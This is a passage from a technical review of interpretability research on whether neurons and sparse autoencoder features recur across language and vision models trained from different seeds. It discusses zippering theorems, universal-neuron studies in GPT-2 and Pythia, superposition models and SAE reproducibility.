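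Neither theorem includes the number of features per neuron. If all networks reached the same solution, a neuron with five features would be as certain to recur as a neuron with one. Each of the $m$ feature sets in that solution would have probability $1/m$, and all other sets would have probability zero. The effective number of sets would then be $m$, and each neuron would have one expected partner, whatever its $k$. If training instead reached one of 50 solutions at random, and these had no feature sets in common, each neuron would have a 1 in 50 chance of a partner. In either case, adding a feature to a neuron would not reduce its odds of recurrence.

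### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

Zippering assumes that two networks produce the same outputs, which is a stronger condition than equal performance. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 features, every neuron serves at least ten features, so the neurons are probably all in use. Yet swapping features gives an equally good network with different feature sets. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two networks' outputs differ slightly. A network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons makes errors, and the errors depend on which features interfere. Superposition therefore allows many solutions with the same loss, even when the task is hard and the network has no spare neurons.

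Real networks that differ only in seed don't produce identical outputs either, as the *PolyPythias* models showed on multiple-choice questions.

Yamins and Nayebi have a version of zippering for outputs that agree only approximately. Let $e$ be the size of the mismatch in the final layer, and let $L_\ell$ limit how much a mismatch can grow when the argument moves back from layer $\ell+1$ to layer $\ell$. The share of neurons that match with an accuracy of at least $\theta$ is then at least

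$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2 d}.$$

Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and is five steps back from the output, and the accuracy is 0.9. If the mismatch can't grow at all (each $L_\ell$ is 1), any $e$ below 4.5 guarantees that half the neurons match. If it can grow tenfold at each step, $e$ has to be below 0.00005. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these limits for real networks, so we don't know whether the guarantee is useful in practice.

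Minimality is also doubtful, given the near-duplicate neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 models.

Yamins and Nayebi reply that having many redundant parameters is different from having many unused neurons. The relevant quantity is the ratio of $r$ to the layer's width $d$, which they expect to be often moderate or high. A standard vision transformer has 3,072 neurons in each of the relevant layers, which isn't many given the variety of things in natural images. They add that language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that training uses the extra capacity.

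This reply is somewhat persuasive. If no network with half the neurons could reach the same loss, $r$ would have to be more than half of $d$. But $r$ depends on the best possible network, and training narrower models may fail to find one that reaches the same loss even if it exists. If pruning half of a layer's neurons doesn't increase the loss, $r$ is at most half of $d$, but a failed attempt doesn't show that $r$ is larger. Yamins and Nayebi suggest both kinds of experiment and accept that the ratio still has to be measured.

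They also acknowledge that training doesn't draw weights at random, so it could favor the special values for which zippering fails. They see no immediate reason to expect this.

For language models, the theory applies to the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues searched, but not to the coordinates of the vector that carries information between layers. But when agreement is only approximate, we can't tell from a bound on the share of matches which neurons match. If the bound guaranteed matches for 30% of a layer's neurons, and 30% were monosemantic, the guaranteed matches could all be monosemantic.

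## Neuron matching across language models trained from different seeds

*Contravariance Theory* guarantees matching neurons only under conditions that nobody has checked in real networks. Gurnee and colleagues measured matches directly in five GPT2-small models and five GPT2-medium models, which differed only in seed within each size, and repeated the experiment with Pythia-160M. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large, varied text dataset, and correlated every neuron of one model with every neuron of the others. They counted a neuron as universal if its average excess correlation was above 0.5. Excess correlation is how much more strongly a neuron correlates with its best match than with random mixtures of neurons.

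| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

The two figures for GPT2-medium don't quite agree, since 1,253 of 98,304 is 1.27%. The other counts follow from the percentages.

A neuron's best match was usually about equally good in every model. Each GPT2-medium neuron had a best correlation in each of the four other models, and the gap between the highest and lowest of these was 0.049 on average, and 0.105 for universal neurons. A polysemantic neuron that matched exactly in only one model by luck would have a much larger gap. A few dozen such neurons among 98,304 would hardly change the average, so they could still exist. But for most neurons, how well they match seems to depend on what they represent and not on luck.

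### What universal neurons have in common

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons are probably important to the model, which fits the argument that important features get their own neurons. Universal neurons also have strongly negative biases and are rarely active. Their values before the nonlinear function are usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gives them high skew (a lopsided distribution) and high kurtosis. The values of other neurons have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a normal distribution.

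A neuron that responds to one rare feature would have the traits of a universal neuron, but so would a neuron that responds to several. Suppose a neuron adds up k independent features of equal strength, each present in a fraction p of tokens. Its kurtosis is then

$$3 + \frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6\right).$$

A neuron with one feature present in 0.1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 1,000. With five such features, the kurtosis is about 200, but a single feature present in 0.5% of tokens gives the same value. High kurtosis is therefore evidence that a neuron doesn't mix thousands of features, but it can't be used to distinguish one feature from five.

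A kurtosis near 3 doesn't determine k either. A neuron would need about 2,000 features, each present in 0.1% of tokens, to bring its kurtosis down to 3.5, so the values of non-universal neurons must come mostly from common features or from small contributions by very many features. That background could hide a few rare features. For example, if the background is normally distributed and each of three features raises the value by five standard deviations in one token in 10,000, the kurtosis is still only about 3.2.

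The negative biases are ambiguous too. They keep a monosemantic neuron inactive when its feature is absent, but a network in superposition also needs them to filter out interference.

More direct evidence comes from what the neurons respond to. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them into families. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or word fragment and occur mainly in the first two layers. Some of them respond to one letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such universal neuron. Neurons in other families respond to the previous token (such as whether it contains a comma), the position in the text, grammatical properties such as plurals and negation, or topics such as medicine and places in Canada.

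Each test labels every token yes or no and calculates how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. This score could limit k, because a label for one of k equally strong, independent features explains only 1/k of the variance. A label that explained 80% would rule out two equally strong, independent features. But Gurnee and colleagues used the scores to sort neurons into families, not to estimate k. They sorted only neurons above the threshold, so the families don't show that unmatched neurons have more features.

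In later layers, almost all universal neurons have a simple effect on the model's prediction. One raises the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050, and another lowers the probability of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A neuron with one clear effect could still respond to several features. The year neuron, for example, might respond to citations, birth dates and copyright notices, which have little in common except that a year is likely to follow.

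Models can have similar kinds of neurons even when few individual neurons match. In all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that promote particular tokens become more common after the network's halfway point, and neurons that suppress particular tokens become more common at the very end.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked for universal neurons in five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through). The table shows the percentage of neurons above three thresholds of excess correlation.

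| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the matches had formed by the first checkpoint. Raising the threshold by 0.1 cuts the share by half or slightly more, so there is no sign of a clear gap between universal neurons and the rest.

The final figure of 5.71% is higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-small, probably in part because the two papers count differently. Nandan and colleagues apply the 0.5 threshold to each pair of models and average the resulting percentages, whereas Gurnee and colleagues average each neuron's correlations before applying the threshold. Counting by pairs tends to give a higher share because neurons that average just below the threshold can pass in some pairs, and they outnumber the neurons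 just above it that can fail in some. Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle layers. A neuron could gain or lose rare features without its correlations changing much, so these figures don't show that the neurons' feature sets stayed the same.

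Nandan and colleagues then set the output of the universal neurons to zero. These were about 5% of all neurons, but zeroing them greatly changed the predicted probabilities of the next token and increased the loss. Zeroing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This may be because many of them identify single words, so without them later layers lose information about what the text says.

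Removing non-universal neurons had little effect on the predictions, but this comparison is hard to interpret. The paper describes removing all of them, about 94% of the neurons, and it would be very surprising if the predictions survived that almost unchanged. If the control group was smaller, the result depends on its size, which the paper doesn't give. The experiment supports the view that universal neurons are important, but it doesn't show whether they have one feature or several, because either kind of neuron can be important.

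### Near-duplicates and rare features

The near-duplicates that Gurnee and colleagues found within single models may share a common feature but differ in rarer ones, or they may estimate one feature with separate errors. Gurnee and colleagues also considered three other explanations, for which they had less evidence:

- Weight decay encourages a model to spread a computation over several neurons.
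- Dropout, which randomly removes values during training, encourages redundancy. However, these models apply it to the output of the whole layer and not to single neurons.
- Some of the neurons were useful earlier in training and never disappeared.

Some of the near-duplicate neurons for "an" respond differently depending on whether the token is a separate word, begins a word like "anagram" or sits inside a word like "gigantism". But these are variants of one feature, not the unrelated rare features that would make the neurons polysemantic.

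If near-duplicates within a model differ in their rare features, matching neurons in different models may differ in the same way. Suppose two neurons both respond to "an", which is one token in 200. Each also responds just as strongly to ten rare features, with no overlap between the two sets, and each rare feature is present in one token in 100,000. The neurons share one feature out of eleven, but their correlation is 0.98. Both would count as universal and have high kurtosis. They would also look monosemantic on inspection, because only about one in 50 of their strong activations would come from a rare feature.

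A simple test would be to remove every token that contains the common feature and correlate the remaining activations. If the correlation disappeared, the neurons would share only the common feature. If it remained high, they would probably share rarer features too, which would mean that a polysemantic combination had recurred. Gurnee and colleagues don't report such a test. Even with 100 million tokens, a feature present in one token in a million would occur only about 100 times, so the test would work better on text with many examples of the rare features.

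### Why most neurons don't match

Between 96% and 99% of neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' models fall below the threshold for universality. If most neurons are polysemantic, most polysemantic neurons must fall below it too. For example, if 90% of the neurons in GPT2-medium were polysemantic, only 1.4% of those would be universal, even if every universal neuron were polysemantic.

Polysemanticity may not be the reason these neurons fail to match. If all the universal neurons were monosemantic instead, they would still be only about 13% of the monosemantic neurons. The other 87% would fail to match for some other reason, which might also apply to many of the polysemantic neurons.

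Under the equal-odds model, if every neuron in GPT-2 small had two equally strong features out of the same 20,000, each would share one feature with about seven neurons in another model. Its best correlation would be about 0.5, or 0.44 above the ideal baseline. Nearly all neurons would then pass a threshold of 0.4, but Nandan and colleagues found that only 11% did. So most neurons can't fit this description. They may have three or more features each, which would lower the correlation to 0.33 or less. But the models might also have far more than 20,000 features, the baseline might be higher in real networks, or the neurons might not work by adding up a few shared features.

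Some neurons may represent dense features, which are present most of the time and vary in strength. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that are active very often have low excess correlation. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and their outgoing weights point almost in the opposite direction to their incoming weights, so each neuron partly cancels the signal that activates it. A neuron that is nearly always active stays mostly in the nearly linear part of its activation function. A group of such neurons therefore behaves almost like a linear layer, which could compute the same output with its units rotated in any way. Two models could use these neurons for the same purpose without any individual neurons matching.

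Features may also be split over several neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives examples from Pythia-1B of compound words in superposition, where detecting the compound requires combining neurons. Those neurons are polysemantic, but monosemantic neurons can also split a feature in different ways. For example, the word "on" can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. One model might have one neuron for the versions with a space and another for those without, while a second model has one neuron for the capitalized versions and another for the lowercase ones. If all four versions were equally common, the best correlation between neurons in different models would be about 0.5. After subtracting the baseline, none of the neurons would be universal, even though each responds only to "on".

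A third possibility is that the models don't represent the same features. Sparse autoencoders can help test this, but their results also depend on their own seeds. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on the same embedding model, changing only the seed. With 512 units, 91.8% of the units in one autoencoder had a match in the other. The figure was 87.0% with 4,096 units and 54.5% with 32,768. These mismatches came from training the autoencoders, since the embedding model didn't change. So if large autoencoders trained on two different models share only half their units, that alone isn't evidence that the models have different features.

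*SharedSAE* (2026) avoids this problem by training one autoencoder on four language models together. Of its 32,768 units, 84% were active in at least two of the models. Joint training may encourage this sharing, so the figure could overstate how many features the models have in common. Still, the result makes it less likely that most neurons fail to match simply because the models represent different things. When coordinates of the vector that carries information between layers were matched across the same models, the best matches had a median correlation of only 0.14. Those coordinates aren't outputs of a nonlinear function, as neuron activations are, so the low correlation is weak evidence about neurons.

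### Matching in larger models

GPT2-medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT2-small, and Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M has less than a third of GPT2-small's share even though it has as many layers and neurons, so size can't explain that difference. The two models differ in their training data, how they represent positions, and whether they use dropout, among other things. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, and every neuron in a group of near-duplicates can count as universal.

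In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) extended neuron matching to language models with up to about 30 billion parameters. They compared models from different families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) instead of different seeds, so the architecture and training data could differ too. Because the families split text into different tokens, the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that begin and end at a token boundary in both models. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other, measured over about 10 million tokens. The method sets no minimum correlation, so the number of matches isn't comparable with the number of universal neurons.

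The number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million gives about ten times as many matches, but the share of neurons that match falls to about a fifth of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one model so that the activations no longer lined up, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

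This trend is too weak to explain the drop between the two GPT-2 models. It would lower the share from 4.16% in GPT2-small to between 2.5% and 3.1% in GPT2-medium, but the actual share was 1.23%. A fairer test of the effect of size would compare models that differ only in seed at each of several sizes. The models of van der Wal and colleagues would allow this from 14 to 410 million parameters, but nobody appears to have published neuron matches for them.

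Dravid and colleagues also compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. In larger models, matched neurons affected fewer tokens, but more strongly, while unmatched neurons showed little preference for particular tokens.

One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript code. Dravid and colleagues used its activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, and it scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose strongest examples also looked like JavaScript, scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. Its examples suggested that it responded to web programming more generally. This is only one pair of neurons, but it shows that two neurons can get the same label and respond to very different things.

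### How mixing should affect matches

Dravid and colleagues explain these trends with a model in which features compete for clean representation. For each feature, they take the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The feature's isolation score $s$ is the variance it contributes to that neuron, divided by the variance from everything else, including noise. If features have importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is their rank, and cleaner representation has diminishing returns, the best allocation is

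$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^\beta - 1$$

for features ranked above the cut-off $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. Suppose β is 2 and the cut-off is at rank 100. The feature ranked 10th has a score of 99, and about 70 features have a score above 1. With four times as many neurons, the cut-off moves to rank 200. The 10th feature's score rises to 399, and about 140 features now score above 1. The number of clean features therefore only doubles, while those that were already clean become cleaner. To produce the measured powers of 0.5 to 0.7, β would have to be between about 1.4 and 2.

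The score also determines how well two neurons in different models should match. If they have the same main feature, with scores $s$ and $s'$, and nothing else in common, their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}}.$$

For a neuron with k equally strong, independent features and no noise, $s$ is 1/(k − 1). Two such neurons that share one feature have a correlation of 1/k, as found earlier. If both neurons have the same score, their correlation is above 0.5 only when the shared feature contributes more than half of each neuron's variance.

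The predicted curve assumes that the two models mix their other features independently. If training favored the same mixtures in both models, neurons with many features could correlate perfectly. Dravid and colleagues tested the prediction by simulating pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons, and the matches followed the predicted trends. But they gave each simulated network its own random background features, so the simulation can't test whether real networks mix features independently.

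### The unmeasured curve

No published study appears to have directly measured the predicted relationship between the number of features per neuron and how often neurons match. The closest evidence comes from image models. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the neuron responded to a single coherent feature. As OpenCLIP models got larger, the share of neurons judged monosemantic rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

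This comparison measures how many matched neurons are monosemantic, but the curve requires how often neurons with a given number of features match. We could convert one into the other if we had the overall match rate. For example, suppose that 5% of neurons match, and that the judge labels 80% of matched neurons and 30% of unmatched ones monosemantic. The match rate would then be about 12% for monosemantic neurons and 1.5% for polysemantic ones. Even real figures would give only two points on the curve, because all neurons with two or more features would be grouped together. Twenty top images are also too few to reveal rare or weak features.

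Measuring the rest of the curve would require estimating k for a random sample of neurons, including unmatched ones, before searching for their partners. It would also require comparing neurons whose features are similarly common and strong. Otherwise, a neuron with five features could match well because one of them dominates, and a monosemantic neuron could match badly because its feature is too rare for the other model to represent.

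## The same features in different mixtures: toy models and vision networks

In a toy network whose inputs are the features themselves, each neuron's weights show which features it responds to and how strongly. This is hard to work out in a real network. Longon and colleagues used toy networks to compare neurons' feature mixtures directly, without labels or activation cut-offs.

### Reading the mixtures from the weights

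Their networks had to squeeze 64 features through 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons and then reconstruct them. Each feature was present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, and the most important one counted about nine times as much towards the loss as the least important. For each size, Longon and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in seed and compared them in three steps:

1. They picked out the features that both networks represent. A network represents a feature well if the feature's list of weights has a length of about 1, so they multiplied the lengths in the two networks and kept the features with a product of at least 1.
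2. They listed each neuron's weights for those features.
3. They correlated each list with the list of every neuron in the other network and kept the highest correlation.

An exact match with the same relative strengths would score 1. In all three pairs, almost every neuron's best score was below 0.5. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, so the low scores came from different mixtures rather than different features.

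Suppose that every neuron had four equally strong features out of 64. Two neurons that shared two features would have a correlation of 0.47, and two that shared three would have 0.73. A best score below 0.5 would therefore mean that no neuron in the other network shared more than two of the four. If the combinations were random, about 99% of the neurons in a 32-neuron network would score below 0.5, so the result is close to what the equal-odds model predicts. But this isn't a sensitive test, because nearly 90% of neurons would still score below 0.5 if training made close matches ten times as likely.

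Many mixtures of features must have been almost equally good for this data, because each feature was only 2% to 6% less important than the one before (compared with 20% to 25% in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues) and no features were correlated. With only 8 neurons, the two networks even differed in which features they represented well. A new seed was enough to produce a new mixture under these conditions, but real data might favor particular mixtures more strongly.

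### Matching autoencoder units instead of neurons

If two networks have the same features in different mixtures, undoing the mixtures should make the networks look more alike. Longon and colleagues tested this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 64 units on each toy network. They then scored each pair of networks by soft matching, which pairs up units to get the highest possible average correlation. (If one network has more units than the other, a unit can be divided among several partners.)

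For the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, the SAE units matched much better than the neurons did, and with 32 neurons the score approached the maximum of 1. With 8 neurons the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had fewer features in common. Longon and colleagues knew the true features, so they could also check that the SAE units corresponded to them better than the neurons did. The higher scores in the toy networks therefore probably come from undoing the mixtures.

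Longon and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ResNet-50 image classifiers and two ViT-B/16 vision transformers, again changing only the seed within each pair. In a deep layer, matching SAE units instead of neurons raised the score for both architectures. In an intermediate layer, it raised the score slightly less for ViT-B/16 and lowered it for ResNet-50. They suggest that deeper layers represent more complex and sparser features, which are better suited to superposition. In ResNet-50's intermediate layer, the neurons may already separate the features fairly well, so the SAEs' errors outweigh their benefit. This explanation fits the results, but two layers per network are too few to test it.

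The evidence from these networks is indirect because nobody knows their true features. Longon and colleagues couldn't check which features each neuron mixes, and they acknowledge that the SAEs might raise the score by constructing new representations. They used SAEs with random weights to control for the possibility that having more and sparser units could raise the score by itself, but this doesn't control for what the SAEs learn in training.

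Their results with linear regression are also mixed. Regression predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of all the units in the other. If the SAEs had recovered shared features, one network's SAE units should predict the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons do, and they generally did. SAE units should also predict the other network's SAE units very well, but they did so less accurately than neurons predicted neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues suspect that the errors of the two SAEs add up.

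The ViT-B/16 result is weak evidence about neurons for another reason. The measurements come from a block's output, after a linear map has combined the block's neurons, so the coordinates needn't be a privileged basis. The ResNet-50 measurements come from just before a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, so individual units matter there.

Longon and colleagues add that real networks might converge on similar mixtures, since other researchers have found axes that different networks share. The higher scores show that SAE units match better than neurons in some layers, but some of the neurons could still be polysemantic and closely match neurons in other networks.

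### How identical features can look different

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how much different mixtures lower the standard scores for comparing whole layers. Two of these scores, representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA), measure whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The calculation makes these assumptions:

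- Each network's activations are a linear mixture of the features, $a = Wx$, with fewer neurons than features.
- The features are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance.
- The mixing weights of the two networks are independent random numbers.

The scores then depend only on how the features overlap within each network. Let $G = W^\top W$, so that $G_{ij}$ is the overlap between the weights of features $i$ and $j$, and $G_{ii}$ is the squared length of feature $i$'s weights. For networks A and B, the score is approximately

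$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} G^A_{ij}\,G^B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G^A_{ij})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (G^B_{ij})^2}}.$$

Suppose that both networks have the same F features and m neurons, and that the weights have variance 1. Each squared length is then about m. The roughly F² overlaps between different features average zero, but their squares average m. The squared lengths agree between the networks, while the overlaps are unrelated. The overlaps therefore cancel out in the numerator but still add to the denominator:

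$$\text{score} \approx \frac{F m^2}{F m^2 + F^2 m} = \frac{m}{m+F}.$$

When there are far more features than neurons, the expected score is roughly m/F. With 4,096 neurons and 20,000 features, it is 0.17, even though the two networks have the same features. Random mixtures score only 0.5 even when there are as many neurons as features.

Liu and colleagues checked the theory with simulations of 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 present at a time. The scores, averaged over 200 random pairs of mixtures for each setting, closely matched the predictions. When eight features are present at a time, compressed sensing theory suggests that about 39 neurons are enough to recover them, give or take a constant factor. Two networks of that size would score only about 0.04.

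Networks with identical features can therefore score lower than networks that share only some of their features. Liu and colleagues showed this by simulating networks with 1,000 features each and varying how many features the networks shared and how many neurons they had. The scores in the table come from extending the calculation above to one of their settings.

| Shared features | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | Expected score |
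|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 449 | 449 | 0.31 |
| 700 | 449 | 449 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 449 | 150 | 0.20 |

The two networks in the last row share all their features but score lower than the pair that shares 70%, because network B compresses its features more.

These scores don't measure whether individual neurons match. Rotating a layer mixes its neurons but doesn't change the overlaps in $G$, so it doesn't change the score. The invented four-neuron networks A and B would score a perfect 1 despite having no exactly matching neurons, because each pair of features has the same overlap in A as in B. A low score means the layers differ by more than a rotation. With independent random mixtures, even the best linear regression explains only about m/F of the variance. Such networks don't meet the weak alignment condition that Yamins and Nayebi's theorems assume.

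The important question is whether training produces mixtures this different. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to compress 1,024 features and recover them, using 50 seeds. Networks with different seeds again looked less alike the more they compressed, while the recovered features stayed almost perfectly aligned as long as there were enough neurons to recover them. But the features here were interchangeable, so nothing in the data could favor one mixture over another. Liu and colleagues point out that real features occur together, which could make two networks' mixtures more similar.

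They also compared 630 pairs of layers from pretrained DINO and CLIP image encoders. For most pairs, one network's SAE units predicted the other network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they trained the SAEs on both networks together. Network A's SAE units had to reconstruct network B's activations as well as A's own, so it isn't surprising that they predicted B's activations well. The result fits the idea of shared features in different mixtures, but it would also be likely if the joint training had simply found useful ways to translate between the two networks.

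### Do autoencoders find the same features twice?

These comparisons rely on SAEs to recover a network's features, but SAEs also start from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 units on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each unit has encoder weights, which determine when it activates, and decoder weights, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the units of two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both methods paired the same two units with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

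Only 42% of the units met this test. In 131,000-unit SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these units had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its assigned partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

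Overlap depends on how researchers build and train the SAEs. Like Peng and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs. Overlap also fell when more units were active at a time and rose with longer training. SAEs that use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat its units as a complete list of a network's true features.

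Other measurements of overlap range from almost none to a large majority. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of units matched between seeds, where two units match if each is the other's nearest neighbor and their similarity is at least 0.7. The matching rule is unlikely to explain such low figures, since Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results with nearest neighbors as with one-to-one pairs, but insufficient training might. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of units that strictly matched rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though reconstructions were already close to the reference SAE's at 5 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well without having learned reproducible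 features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each unit reappeared in the others. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of units were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it leveled off at around 8%.

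Removing the stable units damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable units more often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. These results weaken the objection that seed dependence makes SAEs useless for comparing networks, since the units that matter most are mostly reproducible. But SAEs with more reproducible units can reconstruct activations less accurately. At a similar sparsity, ReLU SAEs had 81% stable units and hardly any unstable ones, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

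Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable units of different SAEs span nearly the same subspace of activations, so these units aren't just noise either. To see how this could happen, they built an artificial dataset from 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 reliably, but units for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different SAEs found the same plane but represented it with different directions, which resembles the freedom to rotate a linear layer. They don't claim that every unstable unit in a real model arises this way.

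They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Far fewer units were stable across seeds, though automatic explanations of them could still score highly. A plausible explanation of a unit is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned a feature, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### Shared features across language models

Reproducing features within one network doesn't show that another network has them. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared SAE units between pairs of language models. They ran both models on the same text and matched each unit to the one in the other model whose activations correlated best with its own. They then tested whether the geometric relations among units in one model resembled those among their matches in the other.

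SVCCA measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 by finding the linear transformations that best line up two sets of directions. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, it gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the units were paired at random. RSA, which compares the distances between units, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. In two Pythia models, 24 paired units for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with 0.15 when shuffled.

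These scores cover only the pairs left after filtering, usually between 10% and 30%. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation and spaces, and kept only one-to-one pairs that shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens. The filter favors units that respond to the same words, but it doesn't use the decoder weights that the similarity scores are based on, so the test isn't circular. The result is good evidence that the models share some features and arrange them in similar ways, but it doesn't measure what share of all features they have in common. The joint autoencoder in *SharedSAE* suggests a larger share, though that figure may be too high.

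A post on the forum LessWrong, *Features of SAEs are universal*, makes a stronger claim about transformers that differ only in seed. It reports that their SAE features agree once we rotate one network's activations, and that the required rotation looks completely random. The author, an independent researcher, asks for scrutiny of this claim. If it is right, the individual coordinates don't match, but the features overlap in the same way in both networks, contrary to Liu and colleagues' assumption of independent mixtures. However, the post studies the vector that carries information between layers, not neurons, so the same features could still fall on the same neurons inside each layer.

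### Comparing features and neurons fairly

The 42% of SAE units that Paulo and Belrose matched is not directly comparable to the 1% to 4% of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found to be universal. The SAE figure comes from two SAEs trained on the same network, while the neuron figure comes from separately trained networks. The two studies also defined a match differently.

A fair comparison would train two SAEs on network A and one on network B, then match neurons with neurons and SAE units with SAE units, using the same layers and the same score. The match between A's two SAEs would show how much agreement the method can detect when the underlying features are the same. If B's SAE matched A's equally well, and the neurons matched much less well, features would recur where neurons don't. Longon and colleagues compared SAEs only between networks, so we can't tell from their scores how much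 of the remaining mismatch comes from the SAEs.

Random differences between SAEs trained with different seeds should lower the match between two networks, so they can't easily explain why SAE units matched better than neurons in the deep layers. But they could help explain why the score fell in ResNet-50's intermediate layer, even if the two networks had the same features there.

The claim that features recur has to be weaker for unstable units, because two networks may share a subspace even if there is no definite answer to which features it contains. The number of features on a neuron, k, can also depend on the SAE. One SAE may divide a subspace into three directions that affect a neuron, while another divides it into five. Using SAEs to measure how matches depend on k would therefore require repeating the count with several seeds or counting only the stable units.

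## Evidence that some mixtures are shared between models

Which features share a neuron could still be partly predictable, even though most neurons don't match across networks. Some researchers have found that the axes of separately trained networks agree more than they would by chance. Others have found pairs of apparently unrelated features that overlap in two different language models.

### Comparing axes with soft matching

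Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for shared axes in brains and in networks trained on natural sensory data. They found them between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. This means that single units in different systems tend to respond to similar things.

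Much of this research uses soft matching, a measure introduced in *Soft Matching Distance*. Both networks process the same images, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ in one and neuron $j$ in the other. The score is

$$s = \max_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{m_A}, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{m_B},$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of neurons. We can think of each neuron in A as a warehouse that has to ship out an equal share of some goods, and each neuron in B as a warehouse that has to receive an equal share. $T_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$, and the best plan ships as much as possible between similar neurons. If the networks are the same size, this pairs the neurons one to one, and the score is the average correlation between partners.

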